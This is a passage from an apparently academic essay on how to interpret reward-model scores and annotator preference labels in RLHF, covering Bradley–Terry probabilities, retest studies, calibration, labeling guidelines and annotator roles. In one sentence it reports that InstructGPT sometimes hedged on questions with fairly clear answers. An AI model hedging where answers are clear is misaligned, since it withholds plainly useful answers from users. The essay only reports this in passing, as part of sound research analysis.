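That is an assumption of the model rather than a finding. Choi and colleagues also say that a substantially restructured prompt is effectively a new measuring instrument, which sounds closer to Bridgman. A realist can accept this, since a ruler and a beam of light may measure the same length. But Choi and colleagues estimate one θ from the language models' ratings and another from people's, and attribute the differences to how each perceives quality. If θ belonged to the item alone, there would be one value to estimate, and at least one of two conflicting estimates would be wrong. In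 practice, θ seems to mean quality as a particular judge sees it.

Yang and colleagues describe the opposite difficulty. They compare scoring by fixed criteria with pairwise choices, and write that each method "is itself a definition of quality", so neither can be the standard for judging the other. They therefore created differences in quality beforehand by prompting for better and worse work, and the pairwise choices recovered the intended order better than the fixed criteria did. This result matters to lawyers because they have independent reasons to think that the work written to be better really was better. An operationalist could say that the prompts merely add a third procedure, in which quality means whatever they produce, but then the result would show only that two procedures happened to agree.

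### Can a reward model be mistaken?

Developers often want to say that a reward model is wrong about a response. The strictest version of operationalism rules this out, because it defines the score as whatever the procedure produces. Borsboom and colleagues argue for realism partly from the possibility of such mistakes, and they quote the psychologist Samuel Messick: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist." If a test ranks John above Jane in intelligence, the theory behind the test allows that Jane may be the more intelligent of the two, and can even give the probability of such an error. On their argument, there must then be a fact about which of them is more intelligent.

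A less strict operationalist can make sense of some mistakes. If a reward model predicts that 84 per cent of annotators will choose a response, and only half of a new sample from the same pool do so, the prediction was wrong. Repeating the labeling shows this without any appeal to true quality. Operationalism can also plausibly account for a reward model that gives gibberish a high score. Like a pressure gauge used beyond its range, the model is giving readings whose meaning nobody has established, though new comparisons could establish it.

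The account works less well when the annotators are wrong too. Suppose they and the reward model both favor "Jacob Zuma" over the correct answer. An operationalist can say that looking up the president is another procedure with a conflicting result, but not that it corrects the annotators, if different procedures define different concepts. We treat the lookup as a correction because we think there is a fact about who is president and that the lookup is a better way to find it. The procedural reading therefore doesn't let developers say that annotators got a fact wrong, which they need to be able to say. With two birthday poems, there may be no better procedure, and calling the reward model mistaken may mean only that other people would have chosen differently.

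## What a predicted probability of 70 per cent can mean

Suppose a reward model scores response y₁ higher than y₂ by 0.85, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a probability of 0.70. That number could describe at least three different situations:

- Annotators waver. Anyone who compared the two responses many times would choose y₁ in 70 per cent of the repetitions.
- Annotators are divided. Seventy per cent of them would choose y₁ every time, and the other 30 per cent would choose y₂ every time.
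- The better response is uncertain. There is a 70 per cent chance that y₁ is better, whatever annotators choose.

With one label per pair, all three situations can produce the same data. A model might predict 0.70 for the higher-scoring response, y₁, in each of 1,000 pairs. About 700 labels would favor y₁ if annotators waver, if they are divided and the developer assigns them to pairs at random, or if y₁ is better in 700 of the pairs and annotators always recognize the better response. The loss depends only on the labels, so training arrives at the same score gap of 0.85 in all three cases.

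Sun and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that annotators disagree, but they note that it also follows from the opposite assumption, that the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random.

### A second label for the same pair

A second label can distinguish between these situations. If each label independently favors y₁ with probability 0.7, two labels agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

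| What produces the 0.70 | Two labels from one annotator agree | Labels from two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators waver | 58% | 58% |
| Annotators are divided | 100% | 58% |
| The better response is uncertain, but annotators always recognize it | 100% | 100% |

Real annotators could easily be a mixture. Suppose 40 per cent of them always choose y₁ and the other 60 per cent have no preference and pick at random. The share of choices for y₁ is again 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70, but two labels from the same annotator now agree 70 per cent of the time. In general, if the annotators' personal probabilities of choosing y₁ average 0.70 and have variance V, two labels from the same annotator agree with probability 0.58 + 2V.

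Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses a response in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on. But they object that a random utility model doesn't distinguish this person from someone with no preference, or someone whose choice depends on wording or on which response comes first. Retests should therefore also swap the order of the responses, because an annotator who always picks the response on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

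Annotators agree more on easy pairs, both with each other and with their own earlier labels, so it is useful to compare the two rates on the same pairs. Many datasets report only one of them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 labeled each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. That rate could arise because individual experts were unsure of their choices or because they held firm but different preferences.

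The paper also treats 71.4 per cent as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels. This seems mistaken. If 70 per cent of experts choose y₁, two experts agree only 58 per cent of the time, but a model that always picks y₁ matches a new expert 70 per cent of the time. Always picking the more popular response predicts an expert's choice at least as well as another expert would, so agreement between experts is a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy.

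### Holland's distinction in test theory

Psychologists face the same ambiguity when they model answers to test questions. Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, distinguishes two interpretations of the probabilities in these models, "stochastic subject" and random sampling. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate both with an imaginary test-taker, John, who has a 0.70 probability of correctly answering "2 + 2 = …".

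On the stochastic subject interpretation, John's 70 per cent chance of answering correctly is a property of John, who might answer differently on another occasion. On the random sampling interpretation, 70 per cent of people at John's level of intelligence are certain to answer correctly and the rest are certain to fail. The 0.70 is then the chance of drawing someone who succeeds, and John's own answer need not be random. The first interpretation corresponds to annotators who waver, and the second to annotators who disagree with one another. Thurstone's original theory fits the first, since it describes one observer whose impressions fluctuate, while Sun and colleagues sample annotators, which fits the second.

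If everyone at John's level has a 0.70 probability of success, then about 70 per cent of them will succeed. The reverse doesn't follow, and Borsboom and colleagues stress that treating the two interpretations as equivalent requires a separate assumption. They consider this assumption untestable, because John's repeated answers would be independent only if "intermediate brainwashing" erased his memory of the earlier ones. An annotator who remembers a pair may likewise repeat a choice that was nearly random the first time. A delay of several days makes this less likely but can't rule it out, and it gives people time to change their minds.

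The statistical model can leave the choice of interpretation open. *Some Latent Trait Models*, a chapter on test theory, defines the distribution of answers "in a persons or in a persons-by-replications space". *Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that estimates made under the two interpretations converge in a certain sense as the numbers of test-takers and questions both grow. A larger dataset of the usual kind may therefore improve the estimates without showing which interpretation is correct.

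For anyone building an assistant, knowing who is asking could raise the accuracy of a prediction from 70 to 100 per cent if 70 per cent of annotators always prefer one response and the rest always prefer the other. It adds nothing if every annotator has the same 70 per cent chance of preferring the first response.

### What retests have found

In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, the ten participants were more consistent where they had first expressed a strong preference:

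| Original preference | Same response preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |

The rate for slight preferences is close to the 58 per cent that wavering annotators would produce at a choice rate of 0.70, but this is a coincidence. The participants used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, so someone who moved from "slightly better" to the midpoint counted as inconsistent without having switched sides. The sample is also so small that, even if the comparisons are treated as independent, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 41 to 74 per cent for slight preferences and 60 to 84 per cent for strong ones. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since only ten people made all the judgments. Each participant judged answers to their own queries, so these rates can't be compared with agreement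 between different annotators.

Because slight preferences were so inconsistent, the researchers fitted and tested their reward model only on the strong ones. That is sensible if inconsistent labels carry no information. But if people waver between responses they value almost equally, their inconsistency is the evidence a Bradley–Terry model uses to give those responses similar scores.

In a much larger retest, people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, following up a smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). The analysis covers 404 participants who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions randomized.

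Participants departed from their own most common answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. This differs from the rate at which two answers agree. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time will give the same answer twice 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The hardest kidney choices were therefore perhaps about as unstable as the choices between responses in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the overall agreement rate was also 68 per cent.

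Keswani and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's other choices and used it to estimate how close the two patients were in that person's judgment. Participants were less consistent when the patients' scores were closer, as we would expect if individuals waver in the way the model assumes. There were also signs of lasting differences between people. Models trained on a single participant's choices predicted that participant better than a model trained on everyone's choices, although the pooled model also had a different design. So annotators probably both waver and disagree with one another, at least when choosing which patient should get a kidney.

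In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual annotators therefore seem consistent with themselves but not with each other. However, the agreement score penalizes one-point differences, which the repeat test allowed, and people may be more consistent when judging similarity than when choosing a favorite.

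### From a choice rate to a confidence

None of these retests shows how likely y₁ is to be the better response. That likelihood is a confidence, which behaves differently from a choice rate. Suppose two responses give different dates for a treaty, one of them correct, and nothing else favors either date. Annotators pick the correct one 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. One vote for y₁ then makes it 70 per cent likely that y₁ is correct.

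Each further vote for y₁ multiplies the odds that y₁ is correct by 0.7/0.3, and each vote for y₂ divides them by the same amount. After ten votes that split seven to three, the odds are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so y₁ is 97 per cent likely to be correct. After 100 votes that split 70 to 30, y₁ is practically certain to be correct, which illustrates the jury theorem. The vote share is 70 per cent in both cases, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to either set of votes predicts 70 per cent.

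More evidence from outside the vote has the same effect. Looking up the treaty moves the confidence close to 0 or 1, but the share of annotators who chose y₁ is still 70 per cent.

Converting a choice rate into a confidence requires knowing how often annotators are right. Return to the 1,000 pairs with one label each, and let q be the share in which y₁ really is better. If annotators recognize the better response with accuracy a, whichever one it is, then

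share of labels for y₁ = q · a + (1 − q)(1 − a)

Setting the left side to 0.70 gives a different q for each accuracy:

| Annotators' accuracy | Chance that y₁ is better |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 70% | 100% |

The choice rate equals the chance that y₁ is better only when annotators never make mistakes. With less accurate annotators, the same 0.70 is evidence of a higher chance, because their errors pull the labels toward an even split. (An accuracy between 30 and 70 per cent could not produce 70 per cent of labels for y₁ at all.)

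A bias that annotators share can lead them to choose y₁ in most pairs even though it is the worse response in most of them. Suppose y₁ is always the more fluent response, and annotators choose it 95 per cent of the time when it is better and 60 per cent when it is worse. A choice rate of 70 per cent then implies that y₁ is better in only 29 per cent of the pairs.

The standard loss does not estimate annotators' accuracy or bias, so it fits only how often they choose one response over the other. To interpret that frequency as confidence that one response is better, a developer has to assume that one really is better and know how annotators err on similar pairs. Combining several votes on the same pair also requires knowing how independent the annotators' errors are.

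### What a calibrated reward model is calibrated to

A model is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For a reward model this means

P(y₁ chosen, given a prediction of p) = p

A developer can check whether predictions near 0.70 are calibrated by collecting held-out pairs with those predictions and counting how many labels favor y₁. The log loss encourages calibration because it is lowest when the prediction equals the choice rate. But a calibrated reward model can still be useless for ranking responses. If it gave every response the same score, it would predict 50 per cent for every pair, and it would be perfectly calibrated if the responses appeared in random order. Predictions of 0.70 can also be calibrated for a group of pairs in which half have a choice rate of 90 per cent and half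 have a rate of 50 per cent.

The formula gives the probability that annotators like those who supplied the labels would choose y₁. This probability also depends on how the developer combines their votes. If 70 per cent of annotators favor y₁ and the developer keeps only the majority verdict of three, that verdict favors y₁ with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. A model calibrated to these verdicts has a score gap of 1.29 instead of 0.85, although no annotator's preference has changed.

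Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, compared reward models trained on majority labels with models trained on every annotator's label. One of their datasets, MultiPref, has four annotators per pair. These are the average probabilities that the models gave to whichever response they scored higher:

| Annotators' verdict on the pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
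|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% |

Majority labels made the model more decisive, as expected from the calculation, even about pairs that most annotators considered equal. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models were about as decisive when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on all the labels. A high probability from such a model is therefore poor evidence that annotators agree about that particular pair. This doesn't quite prove that the models were miscalibrated, because a calibrated model that couldn't recognize contested pairs from the text would give them the same predictions as other pairs.

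Calibration can also worsen over time, so a model that matches people's choice rates one week could miss them the next. For the least stable participants in Keswani and colleagues' study, models trained on one session generally made more errors the further ahead they predicted.

A reward model can be calibrated to annotators' choices without being calibrated to correctness. If annotators pick the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, a model calibrated to their choices should predict 80 per cent even if the answer it favors is always correct. When annotators prefer fluent but false answers, the predicted probability can instead overstate the chance that the favored answer is correct. A developer who wants probabilities of correctness can take pairs with known answers, group them by predicted probability, and measure how often the higher-scoring response in each group is correct. Those rates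 can then replace the original probabilities, but only for pairs similar enough that annotators make the same kinds of mistakes on them.

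## What labeling instructions ask annotators to report

A reward model learns to predict how annotators answer a particular question, so the meaning of its score depends partly on how developers worded the question and whom they allowed to answer it. Developers can ask annotators to report their own preferences, make a judgment they can get wrong, or apply someone else's standard, and they have often asked for a mixture.

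### What four projects asked for

InstructGPT's developers wrote in 2022, in a passage that Coyne quotes, that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the labeling instructions themselves and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They screened applicants and tended to turn away anyone who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

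Anthropic's researchers did almost the opposite that year. In a passage Coyne quotes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they say they did not want to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement.

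*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) told annotators to consider whether a response was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they preferred aesthetically. Annotators were then to decide "based on your judgment and based on your own preference". The instructions didn't say which to follow if an annotator preferred the less accurate response. Yet Dubois and colleagues selected annotators as if the questions had right answers. They labeled some test pairs themselves and hired the 16 applicants who agreed with them most.

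More recent guidelines can leave much less to the annotator. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from the chip company Nvidia. Their guidelines attach conditions to each answer:

| Answer | When annotators should give it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | The difference is minor or a matter of personal preference |
| Better | One response is clearly better, but not by a wide margin; for example, both are correct and one is much clearer |
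| Much better | The difference is large; for example, one response is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake |
| Neither is valid | Both responses are so bad that there is no point in picking a winner |

Wang and colleagues illustrate the rules with a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England but gets those details right. Annotators should choose the first because the user asked about the winner. They may check claims with a search engine but not with AI tools, and should avoid phrases such as "I think that" when explaining their choice. Personal preference can decide only close cases, and if two responses seem tied, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one.

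Even with written rules, the company that manages the annotators may affect their answers. Annotators from Scale AI mostly gave clear verdicts, while those from Translated, who handled the languages other than English, more often gave hedged ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to make stronger judgments. Alternatively, they write, the non-English prompts may have been easier, which would have made the responses closer in quality.

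### Screening and filtering

Screening annotators can change a score even when no one's preferences change. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants prefer cautious answers, as the researchers do, and 40 prefer confident ones. If a screening test admits 54 of the first group and 12 of the second, the share of labels for cautious answers rises from 60 to 82 per cent, and the fitted score gap rises from 0.41 to 1.50. This is an improvement if the researchers want annotators to apply the researchers' own standard, but it is a sampling bias if they want to measure what people prefer.

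Filtering the labels afterwards has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues collected three to five annotations for each pair and kept the three that agreed most closely. They report an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and attribute part of it to the filtering. Any five votes between two responses include at least three for the same one, so even five random votes would look unanimous after keeping the three that agree most. The filter also compares how strongly annotators preferred a response, and it removes nothing when a pair has only three annotations, so filtering doesn't explain all of the agreement. But the score is still weak evidence that the annotators had found a real difference in quality.

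Wang and colleagues also discard pairs on which the remaining three annotators differ widely, because the task may have been too subjective or someone may have missed something important. This is reasonable cleaning if the score is meant to measure quality, but if it is meant to measure preference, the filter removes the pairs that show most clearly where people's tastes differ.

Selecting annotators who agree with the researchers doesn't necessarily make them agree more with each other. InstructGPT's developers also hired labelers without a screening test, and those labelers agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the screened labelers.

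### Asking for opinions or for the application of a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways to collect labels on questions where people hold different but valid beliefs. In *descriptive* annotation, researchers encourage annotators to give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. In *prescriptive* annotation, researchers write one belief into the guidelines and ask all annotators to apply it. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

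When annotators disagree in a prescriptive project, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the researchers need to fix the problem. In a descriptive project, the disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to record, or it may come from carelessness, and it is hard to tell which without a correct label.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

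| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The descriptive group's kappa is low because about four-fifths of its labels must have been the same, and two annotators would then agree about two-thirds of the time by chance.

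The control group was told that there were criteria but received no detailed guidelines, and its members agreed no more than people who reported their personal feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that the control group's members relied on their own views. Wording a question as if it had an objective answer therefore seems to do little unless annotators also learn how to find that answer.

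The experiment used single posts, not pairs of responses, but a similar effect on comparisons would widen the gaps between a reward model's scores. If annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, detailed guidelines would double the score gap, from 1.7 (at 73.9 per cent agreement) to 3.4 (at 93.7 per cent).

High agreement doesn't show that the guidelines define hate speech well, but Röttger and colleagues argue that writing the definition down at least lets others read and challenge it. They also warn that guidelines inevitably leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment.

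### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne divides annotators' roles more finely, into extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and exercising authority. Prescriptive annotation is close to the first role. Descriptive annotation can supply evidence about what a community believes or let the community exercise authority. Neither "prescriptive" nor "descriptive" quite covers evidence about facts. An annotator who looks up the president of South Africa isn't surveying beliefs, and the answer doesn't depend on the guidelines.

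The roles differ in how designers should respond when they disagree with their annotators. If annotators only extend the designers' judgment, the designers can overrule them. If annotators provide evidence, the designers have some reason to change their minds. If annotators have authority, the designers have a reason to act on the annotators' decision even if the designers still think it is mistaken.

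Coyne works out what each role implies for collecting and combining labels:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels; measure agreement | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this true, given what you know? | Measure agreement | One verdict is usually enough |
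| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid both agreement and designers' labels | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be unable to produce this? | Avoid both agreement and designers' labels | Whatever is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

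The advice on combining judgments of fact follows from the jury theorem. When designers ask about a community's views, they want to know how those views are divided, so reducing a 70–30 split to a single verdict would discard that information.

Authority has the most demanding conditions. A contractor doesn't acquire the right to decide how a chatbot behaves just by accepting a labeling job. Coyne argues that a group could acquire that right if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. Such a group would resemble a small legislature. Few developers have given annotators that power.

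The question about what most people would find offensive also shows how an annotator can report a preference that isn't their own. Developers sometimes ask language models acting as annotators to do the same. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), one prompt asks a judge model to use its overall judgment about whether a response is harmful. Another introduces the model as an expert on the quality of online content and asks it to predict which of two answers Reddit readers will upvote. The correct reply to that prompt is the more popular answer, even though an expert might think the other one is better.

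### When the roles conflict

Coyne mainly objects that many pipelines combine conflicting roles. In *self-defeat*, one part of the process undermines another, as when designers survey a community's standards but remove the annotators who disagree with them. Coyne finds milder cases in both 2022 projects. Anthropic's researchers valued their workers' own interpretations but discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which would have mixed in the researchers' views. InstructGPT's developers wanted annotators to extend the developers' own judgments, but also asked applicants how well they could identify speech sensitive for different groups, as if looking for independent expertise. The same reasoning applies to *AlpacaFarm*, which asked for personal preferences from people whom Dubois and colleagues had chosen for agreeing with them.

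*Fragmentation* occurs when the instructions leave annotators unsure of their role. InstructGPT's labelers were supposed to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One labeler could take this to mean applying company policy, another consulting community standards, and a third using their own conscience. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators often agree so little.

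Annotators in Röttger and colleagues' control group had low agreement, as Coyne would predict, but they seem to have resolved the ambiguity in the same way, by applying their own views. If that is typical, labels collected under vague instructions mostly reflect personal opinion, which makes them easier to interpret than labels from annotators answering in different roles. But this was a single experiment on hate speech, and people may react differently to a word like "helpful", which makes them think about what someone else needs.

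Coyne considers *misattribution* especially serious. A company might announce that it defers to experts or representatives of the public while its own staff still decide the difficult cases. If the assistant then causes harm, the annotators would appear responsible, even though the company kept most of the control.

Labels can consistently combine some of the roles of evidence, authority and extension. Evidence and authority can support each other, as when we accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members were chosen at random. Extending the designers' judgment can also involve gathering evidence. If the designers only want the assistant to be accurate, extending their judgment means hiring people who know the facts, even people who would correct them. Evidence and extension can also overlap when annotators apply rules. Researchers at DeepMind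 asked annotators whether responses broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Coyne treats the answers as evidence, since there seems to be a fact about whether a response breaks such a rule. But the researchers chose the rules, so the annotators were arguably extending the researchers' standard as well.

Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for each aspect of a response and choosing the annotators' role to suit each one. Experts would supply evidence about the dose of a medicine. Designers could settle the assistant's tone, which is mostly a matter of style. Coyne would use authority to decide whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, because whether to refuse is a political choice even though who won is a fact. Separate labels would be easier to interpret, but reinforcement learning usually needs a single score,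 so somebody still has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone. Coyne replies that this decision is already implicit in ordinary pipelines, and that designers can ask which of the three roles should settle it.

### The designers' standard

The score may measure what the designers would have chosen, rather than what annotators like or how good a response is. Suppose a user asks for a toast for a friend's retirement party. One response teases the friend about his age, and the other is polite but dull. The annotator prefers the teasing one, and so would the guests. But the company has told annotators to reject jokes about age, so a conscientious annotator chooses the dull one. The label then reflects the company's rule rather than the annotator's preference or what would serve the user best.

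The designers' standard is external to the annotator, as the quality reading requires. But that standard may be only the designers' taste, in which case the reward model is still learning a preference, the designers' rather than the annotator's. The natural test of such a score is to have the designers compare new pairs and see whether the reward model predicts their choices. A model could pass that test and still give higher scores to responses that repeat a factual error the designers share.

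This also assumes that the designers share a single standard. The researchers in the Reddit summarization project often disagreed, so labelers who tried to extend "the researchers' judgment" sometimes had to choose between researchers.

### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried adapting people to the statistical model, whereas developers usually adapt the model to people. Their participants compared short paths a vehicle took across a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point per move, gained 1 for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these values before comparing any paths, so the researchers knew the correct reward function and could check how well an algorithm recovered it.

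The sigmoid formula takes a number for each path, usually the *partial return*, which is the total points collected along the path. Another option is *regret*, the number of points lost by departing from the best possible play. Suppose the goal is five moves away. Path A makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −3 + 2 = −1. Path B makes three moves toward the goal, for a total of −3. For someone who judges by partial return, A is better by 2 points, and the formula gives an 88 per cent chance of choosing it. But after path A the vehicle is eight moves from the goal and can finish with at most −1 − 8 + 50 = 41 points, while after path B it can finish with −3 − 2 + 50 = 45, the best possible. The regrets are therefore 4 and 0, and the formula gives someone who judges by regret a 98 per cent chance of choosing B.

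Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to compare paths by partial return or by regret. They displayed the relevant measure for each path on the screen, taught people to calculate it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage people to judge by regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making".

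| Intervention | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching the calculation | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

Teaching people about regret may have failed to carry over to a new game because calculating it tired them. Participants also tended to follow regret without prompting, which left less room for improvement.

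In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. The question did not significantly have that effect, but it moved people significantly toward regret, which the researchers had not intended. Even in a simple game, it can be hard to predict how people will interpret a question.

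When people's choices followed the assumed rule more closely, the algorithm was usually better at learning a reward function that led to near-optimal play, but there were exceptions. People who had learned to calculate partial return followed it more closely than the control group, yet the algorithm learned worse reward functions from their choices. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the right reward function from partial returns. In the new game, teaching people about regret didn't measurably change their choices, but the algorithm still learned better from those choices.

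### Better measurement or a different one

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change how people turn their reward function into choices without changing the function itself. That is plausible in their game because they had told every participant what a coin was worth. If the algorithm recovers those values more accurately after participants are taught, the teaching has improved the measurement.

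Comparing chatbot responses is different, because nobody assigns points to warmth or brevity beforehand. Instructions about how to choose can easily become instructions about what to value. Wang and colleagues, for example, tell annotators to break ties in favor of the shorter response. This may be sensible, but an annotator who follows the rule is no longer reporting a preference about length. InstructGPT's developers suspected a larger effect of this kind. Their model sometimes hedged on questions with fairly clear answers, and they thought this might be partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility.

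Annotators may also change their answers because they know what the labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it norms they wanted it to have. Those labels would be poor evidence of what the annotators prefer for themselves, but they might be what a designer who grants annotators authority wants.

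Whether teaching annotators improves the measurement therefore depends on what the developer set out to measure. Letting them use a search engine helps on almost any view, since an annotator who wants the correct answer is more likely to pick it. Teaching them a company's policy improves a measurement of compliance with that policy, but it spoils a survey of their own preferences, even if it raises agreement.

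A developer could find out which kind of change has occurred by training a random subset of annotators and giving all of them the same pairs. Suppose untrained annotators choose y₁ over y₂ 60 per cent of the time, and y₃ over y₄ equally often. If trained annotators make both choices 80 per cent of the time, they are probably applying roughly the same standard with less noise. If they choose y₁ 80 per cent of the time but y₃ only 30 per cent, the training has reversed the majority choice between y₃ and y₄. The developer can't tell from the choices alone whether the training corrected a mistake or replaced one standard with another. If y₃ contains a false claim that the untrained annotators missed, the training probably corrected a mistake. If y₃ is just more informal, the developer has probably taught the annotators to prefer a different style.

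## How annotator disagreement is interpreted

Zhang and colleagues list a pair of responses from the MultiPref dataset among those that divided annotators. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One response discusses style, personal preference and other factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. The votes don't show why annotators disagreed, but the reason affects what a score fitted to those votes can mean.

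### Four sources of a split vote

If 70 of 100 annotators choose the longer answer, the split could have several explanations. The longer answer might contain a false claim about silver that the 70 overlooked. The 70 might like detail more than the other 30. The two groups might have understood "better" differently, one as more informative and the other as more useful to someone standing in a shop. Or most annotators might have had no preference and picked the longer answer because it looked like more work had gone into it.

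| Source of disagreement | If the same people compare again | What could reduce it | Reading it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Careless slips change, false beliefs persist | Checking the facts | Quality |
| Different tastes or values | They choose the same way | Only a change of mind | Preference |
| Different understandings of the question | They choose the same way | A clearer question | Neither |
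| No settled view | Choices change, or follow wording and layout | Letting people skip the pair | Procedural |

If annotators disagree because some of them made errors, that supports the quality reading, since a vote can only be mistaken if there is a fact for it to get wrong. An accidental click is an exception, because it misreports the annotator's preference. If annotators disagree because they understood the question differently, that supports neither the quality nor the preference reading, since their votes answer two different questions and the score averages the answers.

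Retests can't show whether annotators disagree because their tastes differ or because they understand the criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Detecting these different understandings requires interviews, or a statistical check of whether groups of annotators respond differently to the same items.

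The text under judgment can also be unclear. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls an input ambiguous when missing information allows several interpretations, and *polyphonic* when several judgments of it are valid. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people can reasonably disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech. An assistant can often resolve an ambiguity by asking the user what they meant, but clarification won't settle a polyphonic case.

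A model can learn from annotator disagreement only if the disagreement follows a pattern. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for handling disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) separate systematic variation, such as one person's consistent preference for short answers, from random variation. They cite Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that annotators contradicted themselves about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. Some of the disagreement between annotators must therefore come from inconsistency within individuals.

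### What each treatment of the votes presupposes

Many developers keep only the majority label. This makes sense if each pair has one correct verdict and the minority got it wrong. A more refined version, which goes back to Dawid and Skene's 1979 algorithm, estimates how reliable each annotator is and chooses the reliabilities that

maximize Σᵢ ln Σ_z p(z) ∏ⱼ p(yᵢⱼ | z, aⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is annotator j's label for pair i, z is a possible true label and aⱼ is the annotator's reliability. Every disagreement has to come from unreliability, because the formula allows only one true label per pair. Suppose three annotators always choose the longer response and two always choose the shorter one. The model can fit these votes perfectly by concluding that the longer response is always correct and that the other two annotators are wrong every time. (The reverse conclusion fits equally well, but these algorithms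 usually start from the majority's verdict.)

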